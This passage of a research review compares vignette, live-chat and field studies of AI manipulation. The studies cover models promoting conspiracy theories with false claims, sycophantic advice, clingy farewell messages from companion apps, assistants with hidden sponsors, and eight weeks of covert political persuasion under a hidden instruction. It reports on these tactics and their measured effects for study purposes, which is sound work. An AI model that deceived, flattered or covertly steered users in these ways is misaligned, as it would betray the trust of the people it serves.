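Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, found that tactics mattered. Their 120 participants each completed twelve tasks involving neutral or manipulative AI responses. On an index from 0 to 1 that combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions, responses that appealed to authority scored 0.58 and neutral ones 0.22. Stronger manipulation produced higher scores, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that more people complied. Each participant also saw both neutral and manipulative responses, as in many factorial surveys, which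 may have made the differences more noticeable.

There is better evidence that lying matters. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. When GPT-4o was free to lie, its arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a later experiment, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points.

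Much of this reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. This comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment because the experiments recruited their samples separately. The models with the highest share of false claims were not the most persuasive. In the fourth experiment, 88.6 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's claims for conspiracy theories were false and it raised belief by 16.1 points, while 40.7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false and it raised belief by 23.2 points.

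These results show a problem with vignettes that vary tactics. A factorial survey might present the same pitch for the $240 budgeting service with and without a false deadline. A live model that cannot use the deadline will say something else, perhaps praising the service's best features and omitting its faults, and this may work just as well. The vignette could correctly estimate the effect of adding the deadline but overestimate the benefit of training a model not to use it. A developer deciding which tactics to remove needs to know what the model would replace them with. Varying the assistant's goal may be more useful, for example by showing readers what models with and without a hidden sponsor actually wrote.

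### What the effects are measured against

The Google DeepMind studies provide stronger evidence about conversation than about manipulation. The card group differed from the others in several ways at once, since its members read a fixed set of arguments instead of talking and couldn't ask questions. The supposed source of the arguments also varied, from web search results in the policy studies to focus-group reviews in the health studies. The cards were more persuasive in health than in the other subjects, which may partly explain why the models appeared weaker there. Participants also found the health model less knowledgeable and more repetitive.

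No group talked to a model without a hidden goal. The finance results might therefore show that a model with a hidden goal is unusually persuasive, or that any conversation about two unfamiliar funds changes more minds than reading six cards does. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it could include legitimate persuasion. The cards were one-sided, though, so the difference between the groups probably understates the models' effect compared with no persuasion.

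Sabour and colleagues compared an assistant that had a hidden goal with a neutral one that tried to help the user. For emotional problems, the hidden goal raised the rate of switching to a harmful option from 12.8 to 42.3 per cent. The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for finance, which put the increase at either 26.5 or 33.1 percentage points. This is similar to the 34.4-point increase in the e-book experiments when a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles replaced a neutral one.

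Part of the increase probably came from the neutral assistant's good advice. In financial decisions, people who used it switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent for those who used a manipulative version. The experiment therefore compares bad advice with good advice. That comparison is sensible for someone choosing between assistants, but it doesn't show how much worse people choose with a manipulative assistant than they would alone.

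Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instead used a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which removes the effect of merely talking to a chatbot. When they limited the AI to human typing speeds and replies of about 55 words rather than nearly 300, its effect on policy views fell by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. A one-paragraph vignette has room for only a few claims, so it leaves out much of what makes a live model persuasive.

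Participants in those experiments were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People can therefore be deceived in a live conversation without realizing it, even in experiments that weren't designed to study manipulation.

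The Google DeepMind studies were less realistic in other respects. The funds, supplements and campaigning groups did not exist, and the researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look them up. By contrast, someone considering the budgeting service could search for reviews or ask a friend. Participants also had no previous opinion of the products, which may have made them easier to influence.

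The stakes were small and the "wrong" choice was often reasonable. The $1 investment could double, stay the same or lose half its value, so at equal odds it would have made money on average. Changing one's mind about a minimum wage isn't clearly harmful either. The studies can detect process harm in what the model wrote, but they provide little evidence of outcome harm.

### From belief to action

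In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,272 people also wrote a mock social media post about their chosen theory before and after the conversation, and each time rated how likely they would be to share it. Three of the four models raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

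Mock sharing increased much less. The proportion of participants who wrote a post supporting the theory and said they would probably share it rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok 4 and about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, although Claude's estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 18 points. When the models argued against conspiracy theories, the proportion of people willing to post in support of one fell by 23.9 points.

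Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. That is plausible, but the same concern could affect what people tell researchers. Someone might hesitate to admit that they would post about a conspiracy theory, yet still post about it among friends who believe it. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not let anyone publish a post, so the experiment shows a gap only between what people believed and what they said they would share.

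Petition signing is easier to study with real consequences. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form.

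The persuasive conversations raised the signature rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The causes were real and the participants knew what the model was asking for, so this is evidence more about persuasion in general than about manipulation.

On average, both attitudes and behaviour moved in the intended direction, but the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, these correlations are imprecise, and the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship.

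Two other results strengthen the evidence for a mismatch between changing attitudes and getting signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the approaches. The conversations also changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

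Researchers who use a vignette to ask readers which message is most convincing could therefore pick the wrong strategy and overlook the people most likely to act. Picking the wrong strategy would matter less for behaviour than for attitudes, because all eight strategies raised signatures by similar amounts. Overlooking those people is more serious, because a manipulative assistant might do most of its damage among users who already half wanted the budgeting service and whose opinion of it barely changes.

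Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a donation experiment with 2,888 people that involved a more direct cost. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser or an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

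In the Google DeepMind policy studies, by contrast, the models had no detectable effect on donations. This is probably in part because Claude was explicitly trying to get a donation, whereas the Google DeepMind models argued for or against a policy and the request for money came later. Save the Children is also a well-known charity, while participants had never heard of the invented groups. The Google DeepMind studies also used a different comparison, one-sided cards, which may themselves have encouraged some donations. A model's ability to change opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it could obtain money if it were trying to.

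In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated part of an investment scam in which criminals befriend people online before pushing them towards fake investments. For a week, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was a trained member of university staff and the other was an AI system that denied being one. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. Forty-six per cent installed it when the AI asked, and 18 per cent when the human did. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human.

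This experiment is the clearest case of deception among those with a real act, but it is too small to support a precise estimate. The percentages correspond to ten people and four people. The difference could be statistically significant or easily due to chance, depending on how many people installed both apps. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game while the AI partner recommended a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred one app to the other.

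The human partners had only six hours of training and lacked the experience of real scammers. No one risked money. Installing a harmless app for a friendly acquaintance is very different from transferring one's savings, and Gressel and colleagues say their figures do not predict financial losses.

### Real acts and stated intentions

The table separates what participants reported believing, what they said or imagined they would do, and what they actually did. An act counts as real if the participant thought it was genuine, so payments to invented organisations are included.

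| Experiment | Belief or trust | Stated or imagined choice | Real act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Views on policies, funds and supplements | Interest in seeing an adviser | Signing a petition, giving up or risking bonus pay |
| Sabour and colleagues | None | Ratings of options for an imaginary user | None |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Likelihood of sharing a mock post | None |
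| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Support for a petition and its organisers | None | Signing the petition, donating |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | None | None | Donating part of a £1 bonus |
| Gressel and colleagues | Trust in the partner | None | Installing an app |

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people had real conversations with an AI, but the user's problem, the options and the consequences were all hypothetical. The experiment therefore resembles a vignette study with a live conversation added. Its large effects show that manipulative advice can change people's answers about an imaginary user, but not that it would change their own purchases as much.

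Three of the projects measured both a belief, or trust, and a real act in the same people. In the scam simulation, trust and compliance were both higher for the AI. In the petition experiments, attitudes and signatures both rose, but different strategies worked best for each. In the Google DeepMind studies, the manipulative model changed at least one measure of belief in all three subject areas but had a detectable effect on spending only in finance. The results for belief and behaviour therefore differed in the size of the effects and in which approach worked best, but none of the three projects found significant changes in opposite directions.

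Most vignettes ask people what they would do, and none of these comparisons directly tests that kind of answer. A vignette about the budgeting service, for example, asks whether people would subscribe, not whether their opinion of it has improved. To test such answers, researchers would have to estimate an AI's effect both on people's intention to do something and on whether they do it. The petition experiments came closest, since participants said whether they wished to sign before they went to the petition website, but the published effects are for completed signatures only.

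## Do reading about an AI exchange and taking part in one give the same answer?

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people from one population either to read about an exchange with a manipulative AI or to take part in that exchange, then measure the same outcome in both groups. No published study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from research teams that studied the same kind of AI behaviour in both formats, but in separate experiments.

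A few studies have tested a narrower difference by randomly assigning people to read a persuasive message by an AI or to talk to the AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved the political opinions of UK adults 2.94 percentage points (41 per cent) further than a 200-word message by the same model. With the later GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52 per cent.

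Other studies found no clear advantage for conversation over a static message. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 Americans who had never had the screening. A single AI message and a chatbot each raised their intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, although people spent three minutes longer with the chatbot. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found that AI shifted opinions in both formats.

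These experiments suggest that conversation in itself rarely makes an AI less influential. They don't test vignettes, though, because participants read messages aimed at them, while the reader of a vignette sees a message meant for someone else.

### Sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. It reports two vignette studies with 1,605 people in total and a live study with 800.

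In the vignette studies, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong. Participants read a single AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. The first study also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. Neither changed how much the reply affected participants' judgments of the dispute.

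In the live study, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the sycophantic AI than with the disapproving one, on scales of about seven points. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

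| Outcome | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
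| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

All six effects went in the same direction in the vignettes and the live conversations, but every effect was smaller in the live study. The gap was widest for the two outcomes that concern the dispute. The live effect on willingness to make amends was less than half the size of the effect in either vignette study, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For the four ratings of the adviser, most of the gaps could be due to chance.

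One plausible reason is that participants in both formats read the AI's words and could judge the adviser first-hand, but only the live participants were judging their own conduct. A few sentences from an AI can easily change someone's view of a stranger's quarrel, because they know it only from a short text. Their view of their own quarrel with a friend also rests on memories and loyalties that the AI has no access to. If this explanation is right, vignettes will predict how people feel towards an assistant more accurately than what it leads them to do in their own lives.

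Neither format included a neutral AI, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore compare an approving AI with a disapproving one, and can't show how far sycophancy moved people from the view they would have held without advice. Some of the effect may have come from the disapproving AI making people more contrite.

The live study also didn't measure whether participants apologised to anyone, so it can't serve as a behavioural benchmark. The closest measure of behaviour came from the vignette studies, in which participants wrote a message to the other person in the imagined dispute. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the messages written after disapproving advice and 50 per cent of those written after sycophantic advice. But these apologies were also hypothetical. Even if the vignette and live results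 had agreed perfectly, both could have been inaccurate about how many people would make amends.

### What a gap between separate studies can show

The smaller effects in the live study do not prove that vignettes exaggerate. The gap between the studies has several possible parts:

Live effect − vignette effect = difference due to format + difference due to participants + difference due to disputes + difference due to the AI's replies

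Only the first part concerns vignettes as a method, but the studies measured only the total. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes other differences between the vignette and live studies. The live study turned away 881 of its 1,713 recruits because it needed people who could recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples. Those examples, such as excluding someone from a group, were deliberately ambiguous and fairly minor, whereas the vignettes used disputes in which the forum had reached a clear verdict. Vignette readers saw one fixed reply that stated outright who was in the wrong, while live participants could steer the conversation.

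Comparing the two vignette studies gives a rough idea of how much such details matter. The second study reused the machine-like replies from the first, with nearly the same procedure but new participants, and the replies' effect on people's belief that they were in the right was 0.52 points smaller. The effect in live conversation was another 0.52 points smaller. Repeating a vignette study with small changes moved the estimate as much as replacing the vignette with a live conversation, although chance may account for part of both differences.

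If conversation usually leaves an AI's influence unchanged or increases it, as in the experiments on AI messages, the move from reading to talking probably didn't cause the smaller effects in the live study. A more likely cause is that participants discussed their own conflicts. This is only an inference from studies with different topics and models. A better test would have people read a single reply about their own conflict.

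Sycophancy made people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends in both the vignettes and the live study, even though the participants, disputes and replies all differed. The direction of the effect evidently does not depend on any one of those details. But because they all changed at once, the difference in the size of the effect is hard to explain.

Comparing reading with taking part would be easier if studies changed fewer things at once. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) began with a study in which people only chose between a human and an AI listener. Its next two studies added a real five-minute conversation to that design, and differed from each other only in whether they used ChatGPT or Claude.

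Studies can also seem to contradict each other because they used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found in both formats that people said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used a measure closer to behaviour. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and their stated willingness to use the same chatbot again had real consequences. Making the chatbot more sycophantic slightly reduced that willingness, though the evidence was weak (p < 0.10).

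Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. People may prefer agreement to criticism but dislike excessive agreement. Both results would then be right, and they would not show that people say they want flattery but avoid it when the choice is real.

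Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, who knew about the exchange but did not take part in it, to predict the effect of the ordinary chatbot. Of these researchers, 82.3 per cent expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, it brought their decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Even the more sycophantic version did not push people significantly further apart than having no chat.

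The researchers may have been wrong because they were thinking about flattery. The chatbot also gave participants information, and their answers became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. A vignette that describes an assistant as flattering could mislead readers in the same way, by drawing attention to the flattery and leaving out everything else the assistant would have told them.

### Saying goodbye to an AI companion

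The work on companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison, because their chat experiment and their scenario study used the same five manipulative messages, drawn from their audit of real apps. The five apps that used such tactics sent manipulative replies to between 13.5 and 59 per cent of farewells, depending on the app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

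In the 15-minute chat experiment, each of the 1,161 participants received either a friendly goodbye or one of the five messages, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

The scenario study used a different group of 1,137 participants. They imagined using an app from an invented company and read a two-line exchange in which a user says goodbye and the AI replies. They then gave several ratings, including how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

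| The AI's reply to the farewell | Extra time in the live chat (seconds) | Extra messages in the live chat | Stated intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

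All five messages kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral reply did. The hint that the AI had one more thing to say was the most effective, yet in the scenario study it was no more likely than the neutral reply to make people want to stop using the app. The plea that the AI existed only for the user had the smallest effect on chatting time but produced nearly the strongest wish to stop using the app. Someone using the scenario answers to decide which tactic to ban first would therefore have put the most effective one last.

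The scenario participants were not necessarily wrong, because the study didn't ask whether they would keep chatting and so didn't test whether people can predict that. Someone could also stay for another minute and still delete the app a week later. The resentment measured in the scenario study poorly predicted how long people delayed leaving in the chat experiment. Readers rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral one, so the scenario would have been more useful for identifying process harm.

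The scenario's neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was also colder than the one in the chat experiment, which wished the user a peaceful day. If the colder reply put some readers off, the study understated how much the milder tactics made people want to leave.

Participants' feelings and behaviour also diverged within the chat experiment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative message. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed out of politeness, and one offered to talk again that evening after the AI described grabbing them by the arm. Angrier participants tended to send more messages but did not stay significantly longer, which is consistent with brief retorts. When the AI said it had one more thing to tell them, people mostly replied out of curiosity. In a second chat experiment,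 that message did not make people more likely to expect that they would enjoy continuing, and it worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

Extra messages are an ambiguous measure of harm because some of them were attempts to get away. The farewells were also artificial, since the researchers told participants when to say goodbye and gave them three messages to choose from. Nobody was leaving because they had somewhere else to be, and people who do might be harder to delay.

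Some evidence suggests that the resentment in the scenario study was real. After the first chat experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of the AI's farewell on Reddit, and other participants complained that theirs had been clingy or possessive. Readers in the scenario study had said they would warn others about the more forceful messages, and a few people in the live study did something similar unprompted. Because these people chose to post, their complaints do not show how common the reaction was.

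### Predicting belief change from a transcript

Researchers can also have a language model read a conversation and estimate its effect on the person taking part. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this on conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Participants asked for advice on everyday matters, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conditions GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting paid products, and in others it had a benign aim or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement.

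Four language models then read each transcript and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Predicted and actual changes in belief correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Shen and colleagues describe this as moderate, and it is much better than chance.

The models' predictions are less impressive for individual people. Participants' ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, in either direction, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by that much on average. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by 14.3 points, and the others did little or no better than a forecast of no change. Knowing the first rating probably helped as well, because someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up.

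The models' errors mostly cancelled out across participants, so their average predictions were within three points of the true average. This again suggests that group averages are easier to predict than individual susceptibility. Giving the models each person's demographic details and personality scores improved DeepSeek-V3.1's predictions but made little difference to those of the other three models.

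Shen and colleagues also tested existing methods for detecting manipulation in text. Nearly all of the detectors' scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The only clear exception was a general rating of the conversation's persuasiveness, which had a correlation of just 0.14 with belief change. The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is their purpose. But counting manipulative tactics, whether with software or by asking the readers of a vignette, doesn't measure their effect.

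Like a vignette reader, a model reading a transcript judges someone else's conversation. But the model also sees the person's own replies, which may reveal that they are being persuaded. People who read only what the assistant said would have less evidence. The study did not test human readers, so it can't show whether they would do better or worse than the models.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also have a second language model play the user, which is cheap and harms nobody. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this alongside their experiments with people. They told the simulated participants to be well or poorly informed about the policy under discussion, and either trusting or resistant.

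| Share of the AI's replies with a manipulative cue | Simulated participants | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI told to manipulate | 64.5% | 30.3% |
| AI with only a hidden goal | 22.3% | 8.8% |

The simulations correctly showed which instruction led to more manipulation, and the ratio between the two rates was similar, at about 2.9 in the simulations and 3.4 with people. But both simulated rates were too high, and they differed by 42 percentage points instead of 21.5. As with many vignettes, the comparison between conditions was more accurate than the rate in each condition.

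Akbulut and colleagues think the higher rates probably come from differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Their description of the method suggests another possible cause. Because no real person would see the replies, they could prompt the AI to behave more adversarially than would have been acceptable with human participants. The comparison cannot separate the effects of simulating the user and using harsher instructions.

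Simulated users share several of the weaknesses of vignettes. A simulated user has no money to lose and no opinion to change, so its decision to subscribe to a $240 budgeting service is only a guess about what a person would do. The researchers also build some of the result into the design. Google DeepMind's instructions described one type of participant as tending to accept the AI's advice. If such a participant gives in, this mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. Similarly, describing a user as gullible in a vignette would partly determine how readers expect that user to behave. A simulated user may also notice things that a busy person would miss when skimming, since it processes every word of a message.

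Simulated users do have the advantage over vignettes that the assistant has to respond to them. They can therefore show what an assistant does over several turns, so they are better suited to studying process harm than outcome harm. In the audit of companion apps, for example, GPT-4o wrote the user's first four messages in each conversation, and the farewell came from a prepared list.

The Google DeepMind results are a reason to be cautious about the audit too. If an assistant behaves differently with a simulated user, the audit's figures for how often apps respond manipulatively may not hold for the apps' real customers. The error is probably smaller than in the policy conversations, because the simulated part was short and the farewells were ordinary. Comparing the apps' replies in the audit with those in real customers' chat records would show whether the figures hold.

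## Do effects found in experiments persist in everyday use?

Participants in a live chatbot experiment are certain to have the conversation being studied. In everyday use, the assistant needs an occasion to raise the subject, the user has to pay attention, and any change of mind has to last until it affects a decision. An experiment can therefore measure a change of mind accurately but fail to predict how the same assistant would affect ordinary users.

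### How experiments differ from ordinary use

Most research on AI persuasion tests people who have no choice about hearing the message, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In simplified form:

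Average effect on all users = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Experiments and vignette studies usually expose everyone in the treatment group, or nearly everyone, to the manipulation. Suppose a false midnight deadline raises subscriptions to a budgeting service by 6 percentage points among people who see it, but in everyday use the assistant shows it to only one user in 20. Across all users, subscriptions would rise by 0.3 points.

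Paid volunteers may also be more cooperative than ordinary users. Participants usually hear only the chatbot's side and give their opinion a few minutes later. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief that their chatbot had caused, so people who come across a rebuttal in everyday life may return to their earlier views. But some effects outlast the experiment. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

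Experiments may also understate everyday influence. People may trust an assistant they have used for months, it may know a lot about them, and it can try again if its first attempt fails. Its users may include people who are lonelier or more distressed than those who sign up for studies.

So far, the evidence that a model's knowledge about the user matters is fairly weak. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had no memory of earlier conversations, another had summaries of them, and a third had a summary of a long survey about the participant. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close to them participants found the model, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.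 Five days is a short test, since a commercial assistant may have years of a user's messages.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured effects in both ordinary use and an experiment in the same group of people. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a purpose-built chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants first used the chatbot for a month, which was meant to build familiarity and trust. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

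For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instruction limited the argument to one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used an ordinary version. The researchers had randomly chosen 632 of these 1,738 to have one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and 514 of them took the survey. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about autumn.

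The table shows the effects compared with people who had met neither kind of argument, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion on three questions (standard deviations) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
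| Belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 1.55 |

The covert effect on the three questions is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support for the payment could easily be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect on the one question they all included, and no sign that an effect was building up.

A typical online experiment might have produced an even larger contrast. Before the study, Velez and colleagues tested the same two language models on 1,000 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. One conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 among the voters. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest people who regularly take surveys are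 easier to persuade.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The covert assistant rarely had a chance to persuade users about basic income. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 per cent of users never saw basic income mentioned.

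Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who heard the argument by dividing the average effect by the share of people the instruction had reached, about 51 per cent of those who took the final survey. This gives roughly 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51). Reaching everyone might therefore have doubled the covert effect, but only to a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a user in the covert condition might have read two sentences about basic income a month before the survey. The covert effect was larger among people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before the survey.

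| Group | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the covert assistant | 0.034 |
| People who heard its argument | 0.068 |
| People who heard its argument and had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the survey | 0.14 |
| People who had one open conversation | 0.36 |

On these figures, reach and timing each account for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of about two and a half for everything else. The length of the argument could explain some of the remainder, since the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The timing estimate is the least certain, because people who happened to discuss money or work just before the survey may differ from those who didn't.

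Velez and colleagues also conclude that hearing the argument more often did not make it more persuasive. They used conversations from the first month to predict which users would give the assistant the most openings to make the argument. The third of users with the most predicted openings later heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the first group.

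Even if the effect had been exactly proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, it would have been about 0.05 standard deviations in the top third and 0.02 in the bottom third, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The study shows that two brief mentions had little effect, but not whether 20 would have more.

Basic income should have helped the assistant as a topic, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. Those questions made up 4.5 per cent of conversations. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent and immigration in 0.3 per cent, so an assistant instructed to argue about either would have had far fewer chances to do so.

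The group that was easier to influence also differed between the two methods. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. The covert assistant moved supporters by 0.022 and opponents by 0.057, perhaps because arguments for basic income were easier to slip into a conversation than arguments against it. The covert effects are small enough that the difference between the groups could be chance. Still, an experiment that guarantees exposure could identify the wrong group as most at risk if the group that is easier to persuade is also harder to reach.

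An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the obstacle. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either followed a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was undetectable after nine. An assistant can evidently influence people covertly once they are discussing the right subject, but the influence may fade if the assistant does not return to that subject.

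Detection doesn't explain the small effect either, since users were only slightly more likely to think that the covert assistant was biased or trying to persuade them. But detection may limit how much more forcefully a company could persuade users. Users of the covert version were less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each, and Velez and colleagues argue that a more forceful version would drive customers away. However, these users trusted the chatbot as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages, though payment for holding ten conversations a week may have kept them using it. The evidence that covert persuasion would lose customers therefore consists of stated intentions, and the experiments with companion apps found that resentment of a tactic didn't reliably predict how long people stayed.

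### What the result leaves open

The study is good evidence that a company could not easily change many people's minds about a political issue by adding a discreet instruction to its chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation in general. The instruction did not tell the assistant to lie, flatter or apply pressure, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company might. Participants also knew they might encounter persuasive information.

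An assistant that was selling something would have far more opportunities to persuade, because a user who asks which budgeting service to buy has already raised the subject. The e-book experiment, in which a chatbot's sales talk raised the rate at which people chose sponsored titles by 34 points, resembles that situation more closely than the basic income study does. A small average effect on political opinion also doesn't rule out large effects on a few vulnerable users.

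The researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the effect of the social media test, most of it would have disappeared within nine weeks. Comparing 1 point with 21 therefore partly means comparing what remained of one influence with the immediate effect of another.

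### Liking an AI less and missing it more

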